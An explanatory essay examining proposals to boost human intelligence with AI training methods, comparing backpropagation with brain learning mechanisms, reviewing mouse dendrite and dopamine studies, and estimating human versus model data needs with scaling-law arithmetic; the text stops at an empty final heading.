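# Using the methods that train advanced AI to improve human thinking

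## The proposal and the two kinds of learner

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the network by showing it examples, measuring how wrong its answers are, and automatically changing the numbers slightly so that its next answers are a little better. This process produced today's language models. Brains also learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between their nerve cells. A few people have therefore proposed making human beings more capable, perhaps far more capable, with the methods used to train networks.

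The boldest version of the proposal is a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI and human reasoning. The commenter holds that general intelligence begins as prewired structure, but that anyone whose brain works "anywhere near human baseline" can learn most of what is valuable in it, including whatever IQ tests measure. The commenter would accept enough language to hold a conversation as proof that a person's brain meets this standard. According to the commenter, distillation could transfer other people's "iq structures" into such a person's brain. In AI, distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

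The commenter then goes further. Human brains could encode the skills and knowledge of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They would run more slowly than the machine and amount to "a somewhat inefficient emulation" of it. The comment compares brains to field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after they leave the factory. What people lack, on this view, is the right training data, which would have to be "dense, personalized, knowledge-traced". (Knowledge tracing means estimating from a person's past answers what that person now knows.)

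Even the commenter expects the training to be extremely hard, harder than n-back, a memory exercise in which a person watches a stream of items and reports whether the current one matches the one n steps earlier. The commenter considers n-back a poor method that only shows a better one is possible. A much larger caveat in the same thread is that nobody currently knows how to do any of this. It may require the help of a superintelligence, a detailed low-level model of the particular brain, at least hundreds of subjective years, or some combination of these.

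The claim was posted in a thread, *What fact that you know is true but most people aren't ready to accept*, which invited people to share beliefs they expected others to reject. The person asking said that "know" meant "very confident" and suggested dummy accounts for shy posters. So the comment carries the weight of a sincere belief, with no experiment or calculation behind it.

Quintin Pope made a more concrete suggestion in another LessWrong thread, *wacky risky anti inductive intelligence enhancement methods*, which asked for ideas as drastic as surgical implants and ruled out advice to get more sleep. Pope started from research at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on how much text a network of a given size should train on. By that standard, a network with as many parameters and as much computing power as a brain should train on vastly more text than anyone can read in a lifetime, so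 people may be short of training data. Pope proposed converting a large model's internal representation of a passage into patterns of sound, light or vibration, and presenting them beside the original text until the person could understand the patterns directly.

Vests that convert the layout of a room into vibrations, which wearers learn to interpret, are a precedent of sorts. But another user objected that a network starts from random numbers and probably ends up representing concepts in its own peculiar way, so a human would have little chance of understanding it. The vest doesn't really answer this objection, because a wearer can check what a vibration means by touching the wall, while someone learning the code for a paragraph about inflation can check it only against the paragraph. Pope offered no trial in which anyone had learned such a code.

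### What the proposal can mean

The proposal to train people the way engineers train AI covers at least three different projects, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One approach is to borrow principles from machine training, which doesn't require the pupil to use a computer. In *Training Humans and Machines*, Nikolaidis (2018) compared overfitting in neural networks with a similar problem in people. A network overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it learns their accidental quirks and does worse on new cases. A person who drills a skill until it is automatic can likewise struggle when the task changes slightly. Engineers reduce overfitting by adding distorted or noisy copies of the examples to the training set, and Nikolaidis suggested that people who train humans should develop similar methods. Nikolaidis acknowledges that human and machine learning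 "have more differences than similarities", but bases the comparison on results, because more varied practice seems to slow learning in both and make what is learned more general. That could be useful to a piano teacher even if the underlying mechanisms had nothing in common.

Another project is to use a trained model as a teacher. The model might tutor a child in algebra, choose the next exercise, or play chess so well that grandmasters study its games. The pupil still learns in the ordinary human way, and the AI's training matters only because it produced a good teacher. If pupils do well, that is evidence that the model teaches well, but it gives little reason to think that brains learn the way neural networks do.

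The most literal version of the proposal uses machine learning to act directly on the brain, without lessons. This requires a brain–computer interface, a computer-controlled device that records from the brain, stimulates it, or both. Software would interpret the recordings or decide when and where to stimulate.

The LessWrong comment combines borrowed principles with machine teaching. Its training data would reach the person through the senses, and software would presumably do the tracing and choosing. Pope's scheme uses a model as a teacher that communicates in a very odd code, and Pope recommended it partly because it avoids the risks of an implant. The thread's caveat about modelling a particular brain in detail concerns a different approach, since building such a model would require measuring that brain far more closely than any teacher can.

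People also mean different things by success. Someone who practises n-back for a month and gets better at n-back has gained a new skill. If they then master an unrelated card game in half the usual time, the practice has made them a faster learner. If their scores rise on reasoning tests unrelated to either task, there is a case that their general ability has risen, which is the outcome the commenter has in mind when writing about "iq structures". The claim about superintelligence is ambiguous. Encoding a superintelligence's skills could mean becoming more intelligent in general or acquiring an enormous number of particular skills, and a trial that supported the second reading would neither support nor weaken the IQ claim.

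The proposal excludes drugs and gene editing because they do not come from AI training. The LessWrong post *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* covers genomic approaches, which look for genetic variants that correlate with IQ, and brain emulation, which would build a working mind in software instead of modifying an existing brain. The post also attributes more than seven of every ten IQ points to genetic variation. This poses a difficulty for the proposal, because it might seem to leave little for training to do.

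That conclusion doesn't follow, because figures of this kind describe how people differ given the upbringing and schooling they had, and we can't infer from them the effect of a training that nobody has tried. A more serious worry is that general ability may depend on physical features that barely change in adults, such as the long-range wiring between brain regions. Adults could then still learn new skills, and perhaps learn them faster, without improving their general ability. The commenter's position holds only if the prewired structure is just a starting point.

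### The artificial learner

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, transforms the total and passes the result on. Every connection has a parameter, or weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The brain inspired this design. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) lists elements that engineers took from biology, including the neuron as a unit of information transfer, its all-or-none response, deep architectures and adjustable synaptic weights.

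The parameters start out more or less random. The philosopher Rothschild points out in *The New Associationism* (2026) that a network in that state cannot do anything useful. Engineers change this mostly through supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer. In the textbook case, the examples are pictures and the answers are "cat" or "non-cat". The network guesses, and a formula compares the guess with the correct answer to produce a single number, the loss, which is larger the more wrong the guess was.

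Nobody has to label the answers for a language model, because the correct next word is already in the text. If the model gave that word a probability p, the usual loss is −ln p. The loss is zero when p is 100 percent, about 0.69 when it is 50 percent, and about 4.6 when it is 1 percent. Backpropagation then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and gradient descent changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

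Most of this happens in pretraining, a long first stage on broad data. Fine-tuning follows, a shorter stage on the particular task the engineers care about. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model pretrained on 2.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took 128 specialised chips about 28 days. Its developers then used fewer than 100,000 examples to turn it into a chat assistant. In these examples they computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, and they got the best results when they also kept training on some of the old pretraining text, which made up around 40 percent of the tokens that counted toward the loss.

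In reinforcement learning, the learner tries things, and actions that earn a reward become more likely. In experiments reported in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), a model made eight attempts at each problem and learned from the scores. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on step-by-step solutions that a stronger model had written. A model copying a written solution gets a correction at every word, while a model learning from rewards gets a single number for each attempt and has to come up with an attempt worth rewarding by itself.

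Developers now use these methods in sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate copies of a model to specialize in mathematics, coding and other areas, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. In the last step, distillation, one student model learns from all the specialists and ends up with their combined abilities. This is an appealing idea for human education, because a person who could learn the same way from a mathematician, a surgeon and a trial lawyer would have the abilities of all three.

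### The biological learner

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites. When it receives the right input, it fires an electrical impulse along another fibre, the axon, towards other cells. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) reports that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons of at least 14 types, and that they are roughly ten million times slower than the switches in a computer chip. The brain compensates for this slowness by running a very large number of neurons at once. This helps a person recognise several objects at a glance, but it doesn't help anyone read a large number of books quickly.

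Learning in the brain depends largely on synaptic plasticity, lasting change in the strength of synapses. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule for it in 1949, often paraphrased as "cells that fire together wire together". In later versions, the change depends on which of two neurons fires first. These rules are local, meaning that a synapse responds to nearby activity. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) contrasts this with the training of most artificial networks, where a global procedure calculates a correction for every connection. That training usually happens before the network is put to use, whereas a brain learns while in use.

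Some of the brain's learning happens after practice stops. During sleep the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, reactivates patterns of firing from the day, and people often remember material better after a night's sleep than after the same number of hours awake. Engineers do something loosely similar when they mix old text into fine-tuning, though they do it deliberately.

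Brains also grow while they learn. A young child's brain forms many more synapses than the adult will keep, and experience helps determine which survive. Some abilities have sensitive periods. Children who hear a language early, for example, pick up its sounds more easily than most adults. In a typical artificial network, by contrast, engineers fix the layout in advance and training changes only the parameters.

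This makes it hard to say what pretraining corresponds to in a human life. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) assigns the role to evolution, which equips animals with innate responses to threats and circuits for detecting visual features. Childhood is another candidate. Either way, an adult student has already finished that stage, and ordinary teaching looks more like fine-tuning. The change proposed in the LessWrong comment may be closer in size to pretraining, but it would have to happen in a brain that is past its most changeable years.

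Researchers disagree about how far the comparison holds. In its favour, *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) notes that the internal representations of trained networks often resemble recordings from real brains. But two systems can learn similar representations in different ways, and a teacher needs to know how the learning happens. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that supervised learning does not happen in nature, citing squirrels, which learn about the world without going to school.

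Rothschild accepts this for supervised learning in the literal sense, where every example has a labelled answer, but thinks nature may have found other ways to generate a usable correction. Language models, for instance, don't need humans to label their text. Rothschild asks what would follow about human learning if AI turned out to be a good model of it, and leaves psychology and neuroscience to determine whether it is. Rothschild also lists reasons for caution. AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that people do not.

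The two kinds of learner would differ in practice even if they followed the same rule. Engineers can read every parameter in a network, compute the exact loss on each word and go back to a saved copy when a run goes wrong. A teacher sees what the pupil says and does, and can respond only by arranging more experience. The comparison with a reconfigurable chip leaves out this difference, since such a chip accepts a new configuration as a file. Without a device that acts on the brain directly, a person can learn from a superintelligence only through the senses, and only as fast as a person can study.

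## How a network and a brain change their connections

Training a network means repeatedly deciding which connections to change and by how much. This problem is called credit assignment, and brains face it too. A pianist who plays a wrong note can improve only by changing some of a vast number of synapses, most of which had nothing to do with the mistake. Engineers solved the problem for artificial networks with backpropagation, but neuroscientists don't yet know how the brain solves it. If the brain used the same solution, methods from AI training might carry over to teaching almost unchanged, but otherwise each method needs its own evidence from people.

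### One step of backpropagation

Suppose a network has one input and two connections in a row. The first connection multiplies the input x by w1, and the second multiplies the result by w2, so the output is w2 × w1 × x. With x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, the output is 1. If the correct answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. It first computes how the loss changes with the output, which here is the output minus the target, or −1. The minus sign means that a slightly higher output would lower the loss. The gradient for w2 is this number times the signal that arrived at the second connection, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The first connection affects the output through the second, so the gradient for w1 is −1 times w2 times the signal that arrived at the first connection, −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. In a deeper network,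 the same multiplication continues backwards, layer by layer. Gradient descent then moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, here with a step size of 0.1.

| | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient | −2 | −0.5 |
| Change (−0.1 × gradient) | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| New value | 0.7 | 2.05 |

The output is now 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.16. More steps of the same kind bring the output to 2, with w1 near 0.94 and w2 near 2.14.

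Both the size and the direction of the correction to w1 depend on w2. If w2 had been −2, the output would have been −1, and the same procedure would have lowered w1 to −0.1 instead of raising it. This is not a problem for a computer, because the program can look up w2 in memory.

### Why this is hard for neurons

A synapse has no evident way to detect the strength of another synapse further along the path. It also carries signals in only one direction, so an error would have to return by a separate route whose connections somehow matched the forward ones in strength. This is the weight transport problem, a name that *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) traces to Stephen Grossberg in 1987.

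Another objection is that cortical neurons communicate in all-or-none spikes. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives at each layer, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points out that a spike has no well-defined derivative. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that backpropagation needs two distinct phases, and that the network must store its activity from the forward pass until the backward pass uses it. Plasticity in the cortex, by contrast, appears to be local, though a chemical signal that reaches many neurons at once may also influence it.

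Feedback also has different effects in a network and a brain. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* explains that in backpropagation, the returning error changes the weights without directly changing the activity of the units. Early layers have to wait for the error to travel back through the later ones.

The weight transport problem is less serious than it first looked. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the network still learned. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Suppose the error returns through a fixed weight of −1 instead of through w2. The first correction moves w1 the wrong way, to 0.4, and the output drops from 1 to 0.82. The output keeps falling for several more steps, to about −1.9. But w1 has become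 negative, which reverses the corrections to w2, and eventually w2 becomes negative too. Now w2 has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the corrections to w1 go the right way. By the fifteenth step the output is 1.98.

This works well in shallow networks but, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, less well as layers are added. A newer approach makes the forward and return connections match. University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a rule that uses small random variations in the timing of spikes. If the connection from neuron A to neuron B is stronger than the one from B to A, A will make B fire more often than B makes A fire. Each synapse can detect this imbalance from the spikes of the two neurons it joins and adjust itself. In simulated networks, the rule aligned the forward and return connections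 and improved image recognition, although ordinary backpropagation remained the most accurate method. So weight transport no longer rules out something like backpropagation in the brain, but simulations can't show whether brains use any such rule.

### What the brain might do instead

One family of theories keeps the idea of backpropagation but changes how the error travels. Feedback connections are plentiful in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In these theories, feedback shifts the activity of earlier neurons towards a better answer, and each synapse uses the resulting change as a local estimate of its error.

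Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, instead propose that dedicated neurons carry the errors. Their simulated cortex has one population of cells that represents the world and another that passes errors between areas. Both run continuously, so the model needs no separate backward phase, and it still learns across many areas. They build on many recordings from humans, monkeys, mice and birds in which neurons respond to a mismatch between what the animal expected and what happened. They argue that if the cortex has such cells, it would be odd for it not to learn from them. That is a reasonable inference, but a neuron could also respond to surprise because surprising things deserve attention, and the response alone doesn't show that any synapse changes as a result.

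*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of learning called prospective configuration. In this theory, the activity first settles into the pattern that would have given the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to produce again. In backpropagation, by contrast, the weights change first and new activity follows.

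In the two-weight network, the unit between the connections originally had a value of 0.5. If the output is held at its target of 2, the middle unit moves until it balances the gap between its value and the 0.5 arriving from below against the gap between the target and twice its value. It settles at 0.9. The first connection then strengthens in proportion to the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, which depends only on activity at that connection's two ends. With a step size of 0.1, its weight, w1, rises to 0.54.

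Prospective configuration has an advantage over backpropagation when one cause has several effects. Song and colleagues imagine a bear that has learned to expect both the sound of water and the smell of salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but, because of an ear injury, can't hear the water. Backpropagation weakens the pathway shared by both predictions, so the bear also comes to expect the smell of salmon less. With prospective configuration, the shared neurons first settle to a lower level of activity. This reveals that the salmon prediction would become too weak, so the network strengthens the connection to salmon to compensate. In simulations, networks trained this way forgot less when they switched between tasks and learned faster when they updated after every example, as animals do.

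Some human data fit the theory. In one experiment, people moved a stick to a target while something pushed it off course, and the background colour indicated the direction of the push. After training, a single trial that paired the "blue" push with a red background changed how people later compensated on blue trials, even though that trial had not shown them blue. Song and colleagues reproduced this effect with prospective configuration, because the push reactivated the network's representation of the blue situation. Their backpropagation network could not reproduce it. But earlier researchers had explained the same behaviour with abstract statistical models, so the result shows that the theory is compatible with human learning but provides little evidence about what the neurons were doing.

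The basic version of the theory still has a weight transport problem, since the middle unit could settle at 0.9 only if the feedback were as strong as w2. Song and colleagues reply that matching connections can develop on their own if both directions receive the same changes and old differences fade. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* objects that this kind of solution replaces the problem of transporting weights with the problem of transporting weight changes. It is unclear how noisy, irregular brain tissue would keep the two sets of changes equal.

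Another kind of plasticity, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, looks even less like gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes how it may help the brain learn across several seconds. Neuroscientists have studied it mainly in the hippocampus. A single large, long-lasting electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can be enough to strengthen synapses that were active seconds before or after it, whereas classic Hebbian rules need the two neurons to fire within a small fraction of a second of each other. Learning from one event makes sense for remembering where something happened, but it would be a poor way to learn the violin, because a student's first attempt is usually full of mistakes.

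### Teaching signals in mice

Until recently, there was little direct evidence to help researchers choose between these theories. To recognise a signal that corrects a particular neuron, an experimenter has to know whether that neuron should become more or less active, and nobody knows this for an ordinary skill.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided the obstacle by inventing a skill that depended on neurons they chose. They picked two sets of four or five neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex. A microscope measured the neurons' activity, and a computer used the difference between the two sets to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one set moved the pattern closer to a target angle, and activity in the other moved it away. The mouse got a reward when the pattern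 reached the target. The two sets were intermingled and started out about equally active, so the mouse couldn't succeed just by becoming more alert. All six mice learned the task. Over the following days, the helpful neurons kept up their activity while the unhelpful ones became quieter.

The researchers looked for signals in the dendrites furthest from the cell body, where feedback from other areas arrives. For each burst of activity, they compared its size in those dendrites with its size near the cell body. When the error was shrinking, dendritic activity was relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones, and when the error was growing, the pattern reversed. This held in all six mice. If the brain sent out one general message about success, the dendrites of both sets should have responded in the same way. In further experiments, the researchers used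 light to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten these dendrites, and the opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

This is the best evidence so far that the cortex can give different neurons different corrections, which a single broadcast signal cannot do. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, while standard backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint. A program using them could tell successful from unsuccessful trials before the outcome only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Switching on the inhibitory cells made the recorded neurons less active in general, so the mice may not have failed only because they lost the teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or only guide the neurons from moment to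 moment.

Reward provides a different kind of correction. Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release widely, rises when a reward is better than expected and falls when it is worse. Mark Harnett, who led the dendrite study, says in an article about it from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that this kind of learning is effective but inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get essentially one signal. In the two-weight network, that would be like sending both connections a signal that the answer was too low, with no information about how either should change.

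Dopamine may be more selective than this, however. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) followed mice from their first day on a task until they were experts, without changing the task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water for turning a wheel in the direction that moved the pattern to the centre. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70 percent accuracy, typically after 19 days and 3,376 trials.

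The mice learned the task using different strategies. Some learned what to do for a pattern on each side. Others learned about one side only and made the opposite choice whenever nothing appeared there, which worked equally well. A mouse's early preference for left or right predicted its strategy weeks later. That preference seemed to come partly from inborn bias and partly from the luck of the first rewards. The researchers measured dopamine every day in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region involved in learned actions. Dopamine there came to respond to the patterns each mouse used and hardly at all to those it ignored, even when the mouse chose correctly on both. Altering dopamine with light changed only some of the mouse's associations, whereas an ordinary reward had broader effects. A layered network with several teaching signals, each updating some of the connections, reproduced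 these results better than standard models with a single signal. *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, a commentary on the study, notes that the model also gets stuck for a while at intermediate strategies, which may explain why some of the mice did.

Some dopamine signals do not depend on reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes dopamine neurons that respond when an animal takes an action it was unlikely to take. Their signal strengthens the link between a situation and the action taken in it, whether or not the action was rewarded. This would let the brain form habits by repetition alone, a process that has no loss for a teacher to lower.

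### Whether the machinery matters

Rothschild responds to this uncertainty by arguing that we can compare AI and people by the problem a learner solves and the general form of its solution, without comparing units, weights and algorithms. A comparison at that level is "not hostage to implementational details". AI and human learning may share gradual improvement driven by errors.

There is considerable support for the idea that brains, like artificial networks, learn from prediction errors. In the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal's expectation changes in proportion to the gap between what it expected and what happened. This is nearly identical to a simple rule for training networks. Rothschild also points to dopamine activity, which closely parallels the prediction errors in some reinforcement-learning programs, and to the theory that the brain constantly predicts its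 own sensory input. If that theory is right, each moment of experience shows what the previous prediction should have been, much as the next word does for a language model.

The reply helps anyone who wants to borrow training principles for teaching, because an exercise that gives prompt, specific corrections can be worth trying whether or not neurons run backpropagation. Rothschild argues that many advances in AI came from finding a way to turn a vague problem into one with precise corrections, and teachers can look for similar opportunities. A chess student might cover up the next move of a master game, guess it and then check, which turns an old game into dozens of small tests. But teachers corrected mistakes long before there were neural networks, so they learn little that is new from the general principle. It also leaves out a lot of human learning. As Rothschild notes, people don't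 master mathematics just by generalising from many questions and answers, because someone also teaches them the rules.

The reply gives much less support to the idea of transferring "iq structures" from one brain to another. Two learners can remove the same error and end up with different internal arrangements. The two-weight network reached an output of 2 with weights of about 0.94 and 2.14 under ordinary backpropagation, and with weights of about −2.58 and −0.78 when it used the random feedback weight. The difference is harmless in a network this simple, because both versions give the same answer to every input. But two brains or large networks may agree on everything they have practised and still handle a new problem differently. If general ability depends on the internal arrangement, correcting a pupil's answers until they match an expert's won't necessarily reproduce the expert's ability.

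The details of how connections change could also determine which methods work, and when. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) reports on an MIT project in which randomly connected units, following simple local rules, organised themselves into a network that could learn. Qianli Liao, one of the researchers, doubts that a learning rule designed by engineers reveals much about the brain, which has no designer and has to organise itself. The article adds that the brain's rules may differ between regions and change as it matures. If so, a method could work for learning movements but not grammar, or work better for children than for adults. Knowing only that brains and networks both learn from errors would not be enough to predict these differences.

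### What a teacher can reach

An engineer can set the weight w1 to 0.7 by writing that number into memory, but a teacher has no equivalent way to change a pupil's brain, even with recordings of its activity. Valerio Francioni uses piano lessons as an example in the article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Recording someone's brain during the lessons would show which changes accompany the learning, but not how to alter the brain's activity to make a better pianist, because nobody knows how individual neurons contribute to the playing.

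Knowing which neurons should be active would not be enough either. In the mouse experiment, the researchers had chosen the exact cells, but the mice still had to discover which ones to activate through days of watching a screen and earning rewards. Without an implant, a teacher influences a pupil's synapses through what the pupil experiences, the feedback that follows and the timing of both.

A tutor who marks the third line of a proof as wrong narrows the pupil's search far more than one who gives the whole proof a low grade, but the pupil's brain still has to work out which connections to change. The dopamine study suggests how much this process can vary. Its mice all had the same task and the same rules for reward, yet they settled on different strategies, partly because of luck in the first few days. A teacher who looks only at the score could easily miss such a difference, but including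 questions on which the strategies give different answers may reveal it.

We cannot infer a timetable for lessons from the timing of synaptic changes. Even with plasticity that works over a few seconds, a comment on last week's essay can help, because a student who rereads the sentence in question brings the relevant thoughts back to mind and can receive the correction while they are active. Language gives people another advantage over the mice, since a tutor can explain the rule instead of leaving the student to infer it from thousands of rewards.

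A superintelligent teacher that could calculate the ideal strength of every synapse in a pupil's brain would still need to find a series of experiences that produced those strengths, and there may not be one. The LessWrong commenter's proposal assumes that suitable training data exists for any skill a brain could physically hold, but nothing known about how synapses change guarantees this.

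## How much data and practice each learner needs

Even if the right series of experiences exists, a pupil needs enough time to go through it. Artificial networks train on far more material than any human pupil could cover. A learner that reaches a given level of skill with less data or practice has higher sample efficiency, and by most measures people are much more sample-efficient than artificial networks.

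The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, roughly estimated how much more language AI models train on than people take in. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to roughly 200 million words over the approximately 105,000 waking hours before age 18. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

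Models also practice much more than students do. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas Patel says that a model in reinforcement learning attempts it hundreds or thousands of times. At 15 minutes per attempt, a student would need 250 hours to attempt one problem a thousand times.

### Would a larger network need less data?

The brain's size might explain some of its advantage in learning from less data, since larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and the largest current models have about 5 trillion parameters, but argues that even a network of unlimited size would need only about ten times less data.

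The argument rests on the DeepMind research that Pope used. The researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants.

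Suppose engineers want the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model one percent larger means using about one percent less data. That lowers the size term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. At the best balance the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If N now grows without limit, the size term disappears. The data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without changing the loss, which means the amount of data can shrink by a factor of:

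(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, this comes to 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the original data from a graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants give 7.1.

The formula assumes that size and data affect the loss independently, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that its errors are largest when one is very large compared with the other. A brain would be such a case, because it has many synapses and gets little text. *Skaling* raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k before adding E. The exponent k drops out of the derivation, because two models have the same loss whenever these sums are equal. Only α and β matter, and their values depend on which training runs the researchers fit.

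| Fit | α | β | Reduction in data with unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, earlier researchers' runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

So Patel's factor of ten is about right, or even too high, for a model that starts with the best balance of parameters and training data. Developers often train small models well past that balance because they are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the corrected constants give a reduction of about 170 times, to 90 billion tokens, which is still 450 times as much language as Patel's adult has encountered.

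Better training methods also help somewhat. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person, if computing power were unlimited. They trained on the text repeatedly, discouraged the networks from memorising it, made them larger and combined several of them. Their best recipe matched their baseline trained on about five times as much text. This made 200 million tokens as useful as about a billion, which is a ten-thousandth of ten trillion.

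Patel concludes that humans "are on a different scaling curve altogether". The derivation doesn't quite establish this, because the loss measures how well a learner predicts the next token, and people are bad at that. The essayist Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict text better than humans do, although humans did far better on most practical tasks. We therefore can't place a person on the curve to work out how much less data they needed. The formula does show that if today's networks were trained on only as much text as a human encounters, making them larger would not be enough to match their present performance.

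### Why people seem to need so little

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A network that starts from random numbers has to learn all this as well as how to drive.

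The essay's best evidence for the importance of prior knowledge is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things such as ladders and enemies. Hiding the main visual cues all at once raised the time people needed to finish the game from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Similar changes to a smaller game had little effect on an artificial learner, which had never relied on such knowledge. People's speed in the original game evidently owed a lot to what they already knew.

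The essay also credits the brain's size, which it puts at about 150 trillion synapses, and mental simulation. A learner that can predict the consequences of its actions can practise in its imagination, so it needs less real experience. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns this way, beat the average human score across a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. People still did better than every program in the comparison on 9 of the games, mostly ones that reward patient exploration.

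Patel replies to part of this case by arguing that the human genome is too small to hold the parameters of a large model, so evolution cannot have supplied the equivalent of a pretrained network. More likely it supplied good settings for learning and good goals, and the detailed knowledge still has to come from experience. Patel adds that prior knowledge doesn't explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pretraining. An educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill.

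According to the essay, a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar notation or programming tool after reading one description of it. But this learning lasts only while the description is in the model's context. A student may still remember a tool days after reading about it, while a model usually needs further training to do so.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, commented on the essay. He accepts that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with a car company's entire dataset is unfair, but says that no existing general learning program could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He therefore thinks the brain can do something that current algorithms can't, even with equal data. The essayist agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave a 60 percent chance that a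 much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving.

They also disagree about how to count what people see. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, about 15 times the information in a large text dataset, so by this measure children receive more data than language models. Gwern considers such totals meaningless because most of the signal is repetitive: someone who stares at a wall for an hour receives an enormous number of bits but learns almost nothing.

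Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. This is strong evidence that the quantity of sensory data doesn't explain human ability, because if it did, losing nearly all of that data should have a dramatic effect. Experience outside language may still matter, since a blind child learns about shapes and distances by touching things and moving around.

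Byrnes has another objection to counting mental simulation as a saving. Someone replaying yesterday's argument or a chess game pays little attention to the outside world, so imagined practice replaces new experience instead of adding to it. A person has to find time for each imagined game, while a computer can run millions of them unattended.

Both explanations of the gap are reasons not to train people on as much material as machines use. If the brain has a better learning method, people don't need that much. If people learn quickly because of what they already know, an adult has already been through the stage for which machines need trillions of tokens.

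### How much a person can take in

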